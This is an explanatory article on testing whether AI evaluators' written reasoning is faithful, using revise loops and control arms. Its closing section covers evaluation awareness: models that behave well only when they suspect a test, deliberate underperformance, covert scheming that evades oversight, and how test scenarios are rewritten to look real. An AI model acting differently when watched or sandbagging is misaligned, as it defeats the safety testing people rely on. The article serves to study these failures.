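# Testing whether an AI evaluator's reasoning is faithful by using it to revise what was judged

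## Model evaluators and what it means for their reasoning to be faithful

A model evaluator, also called an LLM (large language model) judge, is a language model that reads a text or a scenario and gives it a score or a verdict. Most evaluators also return written reasoning, usually a few sentences but sometimes pages, that explains why an essay earned a 4, for example, or why a transcript looks alarming. Researchers call this reasoning faithful when it gives the reasons that actually produced the score. Faithfulness matters because people act on those reasons. One way to check it is a revise loop, in which an editor changes the text in line with the reasoning and the same evaluator scores it again.

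### What an evaluator receives and returns

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation as a function with four inputs: the item, the criteria, the mode of comparison and, optionally, a reference answer. In pointwise mode the evaluator scores one item, in pairwise mode it picks the better of two, and in listwise mode it ranks a whole set. The modes can disagree, so an evaluator that gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 may still prefer B when comparing the two directly. The output has up to three parts: the result, an explanation of it, and feedback on how to improve the item. Explanation and feedback are easy to confuse, but good advice about an essay need not be a reason for its score.

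Evaluators usually receive their criteria as a rubric, a list of what to look for and how to grade it. The judge in *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a system for analysing the security of mobile networks, receives a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer and a rubric for that item. It returns four sub-scores between 0 and 1, then a short paragraph of reasons. Designers can also give the evaluator one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared both arrangements and favoured separate criteria, because an evaluator's impression on one criterion can affect its judgment of the others, as happens with human raters.

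Safety researchers are among the people who depend on these scores. In Petri, an automated auditing tool, one model engages a target model in a simulated scenario, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, including how concerning the target's behaviour was and whether the target said it suspected a test. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), findings from such audits go directly into system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes evaluators as also being one source of the rewards from which a model learns what to produce during training. It lists their known biases, such as a preference for their own output.

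Some researchers collect an evaluator's reasons without trusting them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) counted words about sources and citations in judges' rationales to help explain why the judges favoured answers with citations. It treats the counts as supporting evidence but not as proof of what caused the verdicts.

### Reasons before the score and reasons after it

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. If the prompt asks for reasons first and the score last, the reasons, called a chain of thought, can affect the score. If the score comes first, the explanation that follows cannot have affected it. That explanation may still name the factor that determined the score, but the format doesn't ensure that it will.

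Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a model that gives its score first then writes "confabulated rationales" to justify it. The evidence comes from an evaluator that rated the quality of code in 54 software directories. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric had not improved how often its scores exactly matched the reference scores. Putting the rationale before the score, without changing the rubric, raised the rate of exact matches from 42.6% to 51.9%.

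That is a gain of five directories out of 54, and of only three over the original rubric. Human engineers scored just 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. More importantly, agreement with a reference measures accuracy, not faithfulness. The experiment did not establish what drove the scores in either format, so the charge of confabulation is a reasonable guess about the mechanism.

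*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) comes somewhat closer. It compared asking for the analysis first with asking for the score first, and found that analysis-first prompts did better on 85% of its metrics. Among the failures, it found score-first outputs whose reasons did not match the score. Such a mismatch suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful, but a match is only weak evidence that it is faithful, because a model that makes up its reasons can make up ones that fit the score.

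Other studies also find that the order matters, but they disagree about which order is better. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), asking for reasons first generally raised the scores that models gave to dialogues. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), evaluators became less consistent when they were told to give a verdict without an explanation. But *SAS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for grading short answers, found that the overall score tended to be inflated or biased when scores for each step and the causes of errors came first, so it puts the overall score first. *AutoSec-RAN* also puts its sub-scores before the rationale so that the rationale cannot influence them. These results make it fairly clear that text written before a score can affect the score, but they do not show whether that text accurately describes what else affected it.

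Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, define rationalisation bias as systematically producing persuasive explanations that cite features that did not cause the decision. Their remedy is a stricter version of reasons-first. The evaluator writes notes on each criterion with quoted passages, the procedure locks the notes, and the evaluator must then score and rank from the notes alone. This made both verdicts and explanations steadier when the researchers attached misleading labels to the texts. Locking ensures that the notes come before the scores, but a label could still affect which passages the evaluator quotes.

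### When only a summary is available

The comparison so far assumes that the reader sees what the model wrote, but many commercial models of 2026 reason at length before they answer, and their developers withhold the original text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, states that customers never receive the raw chain of thought. They can receive a summary written by a different model, but Claude 5 and later models return no thinking text by default. OpenAI also does not return the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries", which customers receive on request.

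A summary of a model's reasoning is weaker material for testing than the raw text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation in the final answer. Summarising can remove hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, and can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. They did not measure how often this happens, and their experiments used models whose raw text is open to anyone. For closed models, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point to limited precedents for outside access to raw reasoning, such as a pilot assessment in which developers shared it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

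Hidden working also blurs the distinction between reasons-first and score-first answers. Customers cannot switch off thinking on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator built on such a model could reach a score of 4 in its hidden working before it writes out its reasons and then the score. Conversely, a score-first answer may rest on careful reasoning that nobody outside the developer can read.

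### Faithful, plausible, correct and useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of faithfulness, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Correctness and usefulness are separate properties. Reasoning is correct if its claims about the text are true, and useful if someone who acts on it gets what they wanted, such as a better text.

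Suppose an evaluator gives a 3,000-word essay 4 out of 10 and writes that the evidence is weak. But length actually drove the score, and a version half as long with the same evidence would get a 7. The reasoning is therefore unfaithful, but it may still be plausible, since weak evidence is a common reason for a low mark. If the evidence really is weak, the reasoning is also correct, and a student who finds better sources will improve the essay but may well get a 4 again. If the evidence is sound, the reasoning is neither faithful nor correct, though it may convince a reader who does not check the sources.

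Suppose the evaluator now writes that the essay is too long. This explanation is faithful, but if the assignment allowed 4,000 words, it is also incorrect. A teacher who knows the limit will not believe it, and a student who cuts good material to comply will make the essay worse. An explanation can also be correct without being faithful, convincing or useful. If the evaluator says only that "some of the evidence is weak" in an essay with impressive-looking sources, it might be right but persuade nobody and give the student nothing to work on. An explanation can even be useful without having any of the other properties. For example, a student who doubts a false complaint about her evidence might recheck her sources anyway and find an unrelated mistake.

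Faithfulness, correctness and plausibility can also differ in real cases. Wahi describes a code library that silently discarded every error, a serious fault. The evaluator gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. That reasoning was incorrect but may have been faithful, because the evaluator may have scored the library highly for that reason. Li, Ma and colleagues report a model's analysis of a supposed security flaw that was plausible enough for a jury of three evaluators to accept unanimously, but human reviewers rejected it as technically wrong. In *Order Matters* (2026), a study of models that judge sequences of images, one model's explanations were closer to the reference explanations than its rival's were, but its scores tracked the reference scores less well.

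A rationale can be correct or convincing without being faithful, so a test of either property does not test faithfulness. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) grades evaluators' rationales by whether each one identifies a specific, substantive difference between two answers. This is a sensible check of correctness, but an evaluator could pass it every time while choosing answers by their length. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness on similar grounds. People need an explanation only if they don't know how the model decided, and in that case they can only report whether the explanation sounds right.

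Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness, which is directly relevant to any test that works by revision. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in its input, but highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never reflect how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg stress the danger of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, as when a human judge relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the stated grounds to be the real ones. Because any explanation simplifies, they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary from task to task and from one input to the next.

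### Two claims inside faithfulness

Calling an evaluator's reasoning faithful can mean either of two claims, which need different tests. The claim about factors is that the features of the judged text that the reasoning cites, called the named factors, are the ones that drove the score. The claim about the reasoning text is that the words of the reasoning helped produce the score.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) puts the claim about the text in the form of a path. Information should run from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A:

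P → C → A

When reasoning is unfaithful, the model can also go directly from P to A, and then at least part of the chain of thought has no effect on A.

An explanation written after the score can satisfy the claim about factors but never the claim about the text. An evaluator that writes "4" and then "because it is too long" can name the right factor, but those words did not affect the score. Text can also affect the score while naming the wrong factor. Suppose an evaluator responds to any long essay by writing that the evidence is weak, and then bases its score on that sentence. Deleting the sentence would raise the score, so the text did help to produce it. But improving the evidence would not raise the score, because the evaluator would write the same sentence about the next long draft.

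Davies and Bearman list three ways for a chain of thought to be unfaithful. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model has already chosen its answer and writes reasoning to justify it, so the text doesn't produce the answer. In the other two, the text does affect the answer, but its plain meaning is misleading. The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, whatever the tokens mean, or it may hide information in word choice or word order that an ordinary reader cannot detect. No single test detects all three. Planted hints can expose rationalisation, damaging the reasoning can expose reliance on extra computation, and paraphrasing it can expose hidden information.

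### Necessary and sufficient factors

The claim that a factor "drove the score" could mean that the factor was necessary or that it was sufficient. A factor is necessary if changing it, with all else held fixed, would change the verdict. For the long essay, length is necessary if a shorter version with the same content would not get a 4. A factor is sufficient if the verdict stays the same when an experimenter removes the other information that can vary. Length is sufficient if 3,000 words of neutral filler would also get a 4.

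A factor can be necessary but not sufficient, or the reverse. If an evaluator marks down only essays that are both long and repetitive, fixing either fault raises the score, so both factors are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. If an essay is instead long and off topic, and either fault is enough for a 4, the verdict is overdetermined, meaning it has several independent reasons, any of which would have produced it. Shortening the essay leaves the score at 4, so length is sufficient but not necessary. Length is still a real reason for the score, and a test that looks only for necessary factors would wrongly count reasoning that cites it as unfaithful.

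Researchers who study highlighted words as explanations use graded versions of the same two ideas. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when they erase the words that the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency measures how well those words alone preserve the output. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they do not endorse. The essay that is both long and off topic violates this assumption. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* applies "necessary" and "sufficient" to the reasoning text as a whole. Sufficiency means that the text contains the information needed for the answer, and necessity means that the model uses that information.

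## What a revise loop tests, link by link

The steps of a revise loop come from work on improving text. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a language model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, and it can repeat the last two steps. A faithfulness test uses much the same steps to find out whether the feedback named the features that the score depended on. Feedback can improve a text without naming those features, so the test needs controls. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) note in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that research on self-correction rarely includes even a simple control, in which the model revises without any feedback.

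### The gain and what has to hold

Write S(x) for the score that the evaluator gives to text x, r for its written reasoning, and E(x, r) for the text that an editor produces from x with r in hand. The gain is

G = S(E(x, r)) − S(x)

Suppose an evaluator gives an essay 4 out of 10 and writes that the evidence is weak. An editor adds better sources, the essay then scores 6, and G is 2. It is tempting to conclude that weak evidence was holding the score down. That follows only if four things are true:

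1. The reasoning names factors that really drove the score.
2. The editor changes those factors.
3. Little else in the text changes.
4. A fresh instance of the same evaluator gives the second score, without seeing the first score, the reasoning or the earlier draft.

The loop tests whether the factors given in the reasoning really drove the judgment, but it works only if the other three conditions hold. If one of them fails, the loop can produce a false pass (a gain despite unfaithful reasoning) or a false failure (no gain despite faithful reasoning).

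The formula suits low scores. An essay that scored 9 can't gain much, so to test the evaluator's praise, the editor would have to remove the praised feature and check whether the score drops.

### How each link can break

Evaluators usually name several factors. If the reasoning lists five faults but only one of them, weak evidence, affected the score, an editor who fixes all five will still raise the score. The reasoning will then pass the test even though four of the five faults played no part in the verdict. The opposite error occurs when a verdict is overdetermined, meaning that several faults are each enough to keep the score low. Fixing one correctly named fault then leaves the score low, and the reasoning fails the test even though it was right about that fault.

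The editor may also fail to act on the reasoning. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models retried problems they had got wrong, using feedback from a second model that had near-complete access to the correct answers. They still failed to act on some of it, and this caused more of the lasting errors than bad feedback did. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted faults in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user. With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the faults, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired only 77.9%. On complaints from real conversations the rates were 89% and 53%, though these are rough because the model that checked the repairs agreed poorly with human checkers on that material. With a weak editor, many correct complaints never lead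 to a change in the text, so the reasoning fails the test even though it was right. When revision brings no gain, reading the edits can show whether the editor acted on the reasoning.

The size of the edit matters too. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, and then to edit the description to flip the prediction. They tested each edited description in a new context window. When the models could edit freely, the predictions almost always flipped, but often for trivial reasons. To make a house expensive, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest edit needed to flip the prediction, the success rate on one dataset fell from 97% to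 36%. In a revise loop, likewise, a small edit may leave the score unchanged even though the evaluator named the right factor, while a large edit may raise the score whatever factor the evaluator named.

Editing models tend to change more than they need to, at least in code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, gave models short programs with one or two planted bugs, so that the smallest possible repair was known. In one case changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. On a scale where 1 is roughly the whole function, successful repairs changed an average of 0.195 more than the smallest repair did. An instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible cut this excess to 0.131 and slightly raised the share of working repairs. Essays may behave differently, but the instruction adds only one sentence to the prompt.

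Unrequested changes can lead to false passes because evaluators reward some of them. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that having a language model polish 40% of a paper raised the average review score of human-written papers from 5.69 to 5.94, though the polishing used no reasoning about the papers' faults. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions in a more confident and a less confident style while keeping the scientific content. Across six model reviewers, the confident versions did better. Some of the difference may be a penalty for heavy hedging, since the less confident versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the originals. An editor who tightens the prose while adding sources can therefore raise the score through the prose alone.

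Sub-scores might help separate the two effects, since an edit to the evidence should perhaps raise only the sub-score for evidence. But sub-scores from a single call influence one another, which is known as a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved this effect among the cheaper models in the study. A revise loop that relies on sub-scores should also score each criterion separately.

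The second score must come from a fresh instance of the evaluator. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that an evaluator that has seen the earlier drafts can inflate its scores. The second score must also come from the same version of the same model. Sunkavalli had 12 models score students' practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, which could hide a real gain, and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to its successor, which could create a false one. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the version and re-scoring a small set of unchanged essays. A set of 20 was enough to detect four of the study's five version changes with high probability.

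Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether revisions were better, so they did not let a judge grade repairs made to satisfy it. Errors shared by the feedback and the grading would have looked like improvement. A test of faithfulness, however, needs the same evaluator to give the feedback and grade the revision, because its errors are part of what produced the original score. A higher score in such a test is therefore no evidence that the essay got better.

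### What each control arm removes

A control arm repeats the procedure without one of its parts. Subtracting the control arm's average gain from the average gain with the evaluator's own reasoning removes the effect of whatever the two arms have in common.

| Control arm | What the editor receives | What the subtraction removes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | Nothing, as there is no edit | Noise, regression to the mean and any drift in the evaluator |
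| Generic revision | The text and an instruction to improve it | General polish, and faults the editor finds unaided |
| Swapped reasoning | The evaluator's reasoning about a different text | The effect of having a critique to work from, and complaints that fit most texts |
| Second evaluator | Another model's reasoning about the same text | What any competent reader would say about this text |

#### Re-scoring the unchanged text

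Scores change even when nobody edits anything. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable evaluator on one benchmark gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In Sunkavalli's study, repeated scoring of the same essay by the same model accounted for 7.8% of the variance, or a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000.

Over many essays such noise averages out, unless the researcher chose the essays for their low scores. That choice is natural, because low-scoring essays have the most to fix, but it causes regression to the mean. Among essays that scored 4, some deserve a 4, while others deserve more and scored low by chance, so they tend to score higher the second time. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the effect to random measurement error combined with extreme first measurements, and warns that without a comparison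 group people easily mistake it for the effect of a programme.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Let m be the mean score of all the essays, s the mean first score of the chosen ones, and c the correlation between two scorings of the same essays. If both scorings have the same mean and spread and the relationship is linear, then

expected rise = (1 − c)(m − s)

With m = 6, s = 4 and c = 0.85, the chosen essays rise by 0.3 points although nobody has touched them.

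Sunkavalli ran into the same problem when comparing models' essay scores with human marks. The models seemed to score the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Sorting essays by an error-prone human mark produces such a pattern by itself. Sunkavalli therefore took essays that two people had marked, sorted them by one person's marks and compared the models' scores with the other's. The pattern remained on two of four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on one. A revise loop can use this method by choosing essays based on one scoring and measuring the gain against a second scoring of the same unchanged text.

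#### Generic revision

Generic revision controls for the polish that comes with any rewrite. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning most clearly. It studies reward models, which score answers during training, by having GPT-4o change one attribute of a text and comparing the scores before and after. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect the score. One review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6, which made the first letter appear to be worth two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again so that it began with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites removed the effect of the typos and correctly showed that the opening vowel had no effect on the score.

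Reber and colleagues prove that this works assuming that the unwanted changes do not depend on which way the attribute moves and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. Subtracting the effect of generic revision from that of a revise loop needs similar assumptions, and they may well fail. An editor with a list of complaints may concentrate on them and polish less than an editor told only to "improve this".

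Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer some evidence of that. When Gemini 3 Flash was the editor, feedback led to more repairs, but a stronger model preferred the revisions made without feedback in 37.8% of comparisons and those made with it in 27.2%. The rest were ties. When only the revision made with feedback had repaired the fault, the judge still chose it only 54.6% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a preference for general changes of style. An evaluator with that preference could raise its score more for a generic revision than for one based on its reasoning, even if the factor it cited had really influenced its original score.

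A capable editor can also hide the effect of feedback by fixing faults without it. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the planted faults without feedback, only about nine points fewer than with it. If the generic arm already fixes what the evaluator complained about, subtracting it removes much of the effect the loop is meant to measure. Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% unaided, which left more room for feedback to make a difference, but it also ignored more of the feedback. No editor seems ideal, so it would make sense to run the loop with both a strong and a weak one.

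#### Swapped reasoning

With swapped reasoning, the editor gets a critique of the same kind and length that was written about a different text. If the revision improves the text as much as it does with the evaluator's reasoning about that text, the specific content of the evaluator's reasoning added nothing. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar check on a program that matched judges' complaints to known errors. They paired each complaint with an error from a different item to see whether the program would wrongly accept the match.

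Swapping in reasoning about a very different text can make the evaluator's own reasoning look better than it is. If an editor revises an essay on taxation using reasoning about an essay on whaling, it may try to expand a paragraph that does not exist and damage the essay, which lowers the gain in the swapped arm. Swapping reasoning between essays on the same assignment with similar scores reduces that risk.

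The swapped-reasoning control can also miss faithful reasoning. Suppose the evaluator marks down almost every essay for weak evidence and truthfully says so each time. Swapped reasoning will contain the same complaint and produce about the same gain, so the difference between the arms will be close to zero even though the reasoning is faithful. The control is therefore strict, since it measures only the gain from reasoning that is specific to the text.

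#### A second evaluator's reasoning

If an evaluator's reasoning helps the editor more than reasoning swapped in from another text, it must contain something specific to the text being revised. But a competent reader who has never seen the evaluator at work could also make a specific criticism, such as that the essay's second source is unreliable. To test whether the reasoning contains further information about how the evaluator scored the text, researchers can have a second evaluator explain the same score for the same text and give the editor that explanation instead.

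Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made this comparison with prediction in place of revision. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

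(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Across five model families, the models' own explanations scored between 30.2% and 35.9%, and the replacements scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of self-knowledge. It is consistent across families but small, since about nine-tenths of the benefit remained with the replacements.

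Other studies find no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned from the same data to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own predictions did, by 0.35 to 0.24. Averaging removes noise, which favours the other models somewhat, but the result would still be surprising if models knew much about themselves. By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal workings did so better than other models trained for the same task, even more capable ones. Perhaps models can learn to report on themselves but do little of it without training. For an ordinary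 evaluator, it is sensible to expect little or no difference between its own reasoning and a second evaluator's.

For this comparison, the second evaluator should have given the essay the same score as the first, or been told the first evaluator's score. Otherwise it is explaining a different judgment. Evaluators also tend to prefer their own style of writing, so if the editor copies phrases from the reasoning into the essay, the first evaluator may reward its own wording, which would look like self-knowledge. Having another model paraphrase all the reasoning before the editor sees it would reduce this effect.

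### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher randomly assigns 500 low-scoring essays to five arms of 100. The evaluator scores essays from 1 to 10, and the score gains in every arm have a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Arm | Mean gain | Own reasoning minus this arm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.08 to 1.92 |
| Generic revision | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.18 to 1.02 |
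| Swapped reasoning | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| Second evaluator's reasoning | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.32 to 0.52 |
| Own reasoning | 1.8 | | |

The intervals come from the standard error of a difference between two independent means, which is 1.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.21. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.42 on each side.

Without controls, the researcher would report that acting on the evaluator's reasoning raised scores by 1.8 points. If the effects simply add, that figure breaks down as follows:

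1.8 = 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1

The essays would have gained 0.3 with no edit. Ordinary revision added 0.9, half of the total gain, and having any critique to work from added 0.1. A competent critique of the right essay added another 0.4, and the evaluator's own critique added a further 0.1.

Own minus swapped is 0.5, and its interval barely excludes zero. This is moderate evidence that the reasoning included features of these particular essays that affected their scores. Own minus second evaluator is 0.1, with an interval that extends well below and above zero, so there is no evidence of self-knowledge. The reasoning could still be faithful, because the evaluator may score essays much as any competent reader would, and such a reader could then identify the evaluator's reasons.

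The second evaluator's reasoning beat the swapped reasoning by 0.4, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.82, so the difference was not significant. The evaluator's own reasoning did beat the swapped reasoning significantly, but that contrast doesn't show that the evaluator has special insight. The test of self-knowledge is the direct comparison between the evaluator's own reasoning and the second evaluator's, which differ by 0.1.

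One hundred essays per arm is too few to settle that question. The researcher would need about 3,500 essays per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1. Putting the same essays through every arm would narrow the interval. If an essay's gains in two arms had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for own minus second evaluator would run from −0.19 to 0.39 with 100 essays, which still includes zero.

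### What no control removes

A revise loop cannot reveal a factor that affects the score if it is missing from the evaluator's reasoning and the editor leaves it unchanged. Suppose the evaluator takes two points off every essay with a certain school's name at the top. It gives only weak evidence as its reason, which also lowers the score, and the editor leaves the school's name alone. The penalty applies both before and after the revision, so it cancels out of the gain. The same happens in every control arm, and a larger sample would not help. The loop would correctly support the stated reason about evidence but miss the penalty. To find it, someone would have to suspect the school's name and change it deliberately.

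The loop also cannot show that the text of the reasoning helped to produce the score. The reasoning goes to the editor, and the evaluator does not see it when it scores the revised essay. An explanation written after the first score can therefore produce as large a gain as a chain of thought written before it. In the invented example, the second evaluator's reasoning produced a gain of 1.7 points, although the first evaluator had never read it.

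## Loops that rewrite safety tests until they look real

Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour have used revise loops to try to make test scenarios that a model cannot tell from ordinary use. They ask a model whether a scenario looks like a test, and an editor uses the model's reasons to rewrite the scenario. The score is the model's judgement that it is looking at a test, so a successful revision lowers it. Two research teams have published loops of this kind. Neither team set out to check whether the model's reasons were faithful, or reported the most useful control arms, generic revision and swapped reasoning. One loop barely moved the score and the other moved it a good deal, but neither result directly shows whether the reasons were faithful.

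### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to tell tests from deployment, meaning ordinary use, and separates this ability from a model's tendency to wonder about tests and act on its suspicions. The researchers showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real session. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large developers scored highest in its family.

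This ability weakens safety tests because their results have to predict what a model does when nobody is testing it. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also misbehave because it assumes simulated actions have no consequences, or deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) put short notes in front of prompts to four models in six languages. A note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation shifted the study's measure of behaviour by 13.8 on harmful prompts and 3.9 on harmless ones. A note that mentioned only the logging of responses had a much smaller effect, shifting it by 2.5 and 0.4. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius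 Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when awareness was removed and fell when it was injected. But Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made coding tests much more realistic and found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated.

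Awareness is also hard to measure. The simplest method counts how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite models that have no reasoning stage and mention tests in under 1% of runs, but show no obvious sign of being unaware of them. Researchers therefore also ask models directly whether a scenario is a test, and use the answers as scores in a revise loop.

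### A probability that rewriting barely moved

Ivanov and dan_moken (2025), in *It’s hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, worked with a benchmark that Apollo Research had published. It tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers or users do not share. The scenarios give an AI agent conflicting goals and an opportunity to evade oversight. The loop had four steps:

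1. **Grade.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads a scenario and gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is an evaluation.
2. **Extract.** The researchers take the reasoning that the model wrote on the way to its answer.
3. **Rewrite.** An editor model receives the scenario and the reasoning and makes the scenario more realistic, but must keep the conflict between the goals and the information about oversight.
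4. **Re-grade.** The same grader scores the new version.

The grader gave the scenarios probabilities between 0.9 and 0.98 of being tests, and rewriting did not lower them. Ivanov and dan_moken then put the rewritten scenarios through the loop again. After three to five rounds, the texts had changed so much that they hardly worked as tests, but the probabilities were still between 0.9 and 0.98. The grader gave much lower probabilities, mostly between 0.1 and 0.35, to the researchers' own real prompts for AI agents.

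The grader's reasoning was fairly uniform. It cited a direct contradiction between instructions in 97% of cases, explicit threats to the model in 89%, and references to monitoring and suspicious technical details in 83%. The rarest of the ten features listed, an unnaturally complete scenario, came up in 31%. The ten percentages add up to 626, so the grader named about six features per case on average. Some features gave the editor little guidance. For example, the grader said in 69% of cases that the scenario was a deliberate test of alignment, which mostly restates the verdict.

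Ivanov and dan_moken also tried four changes of their own. They doubled the length of the scenarios twice with extra documents and chatter, changed the user's goals midway, softened the dilemma, and made the style less formal, with jargon and occasional typos. All four changes combined with two rounds of rewriting lowered the probability to between 0.80 and 0.90. Four or five rounds lowered it to about 0.75 to 0.80 but made the scenarios unusable. Acting on the grader's reasons accounts for only part of this drop. Softening the dilemma addresses the grader's main complaint, but typos and jargon address none of its listed complaints, and the published figures are for all four changes together.

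### Why the rewriting may have failed

One possible explanation is that the reasons were unfaithful, and something the grader did not name, possibly the prompt's format, kept the probability high. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open-weight models and could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work in which standard classifiers of this type mostly tracked a prompt's format rather than whether it came from a test. If the grader also relied on format, an editor could rewrite the plot many times without affecting the score.

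High stakes may also lead a grader to judge a scenario unrealistic. A reader of the post suggested that models treat any high-stakes situation or serious moral dilemma as a likely test, which would usually be a good guess. Kissane and colleagues later found a similar tendency in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to pick the harmful conversations as less realistic when it compared pairs of real ones. Gemini 3 Pro did so less. A grader with this habit might cite a contradiction or a threat when it was responding to the seriousness of the situation.

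A simpler explanation is that the editor had instructions to keep the feature the grader named most often. That meant keeping the conflict, which the grader cited in 97% of cases, and probably some of the references to monitoring, which it cited in 83%. If those reasons were faithful, the score should have stayed high, and it did.

In a comment under the post, an author reported that when the researchers did not ask the editor to preserve the conflict, the grader stopped judging the rewritten scenario to be a test. This result is more informative than the main experiment because it seems to compare two versions of the same loop that differ in one instruction. If the same editor rewrote the text in both, the general effects of rewriting cannot explain the difference.

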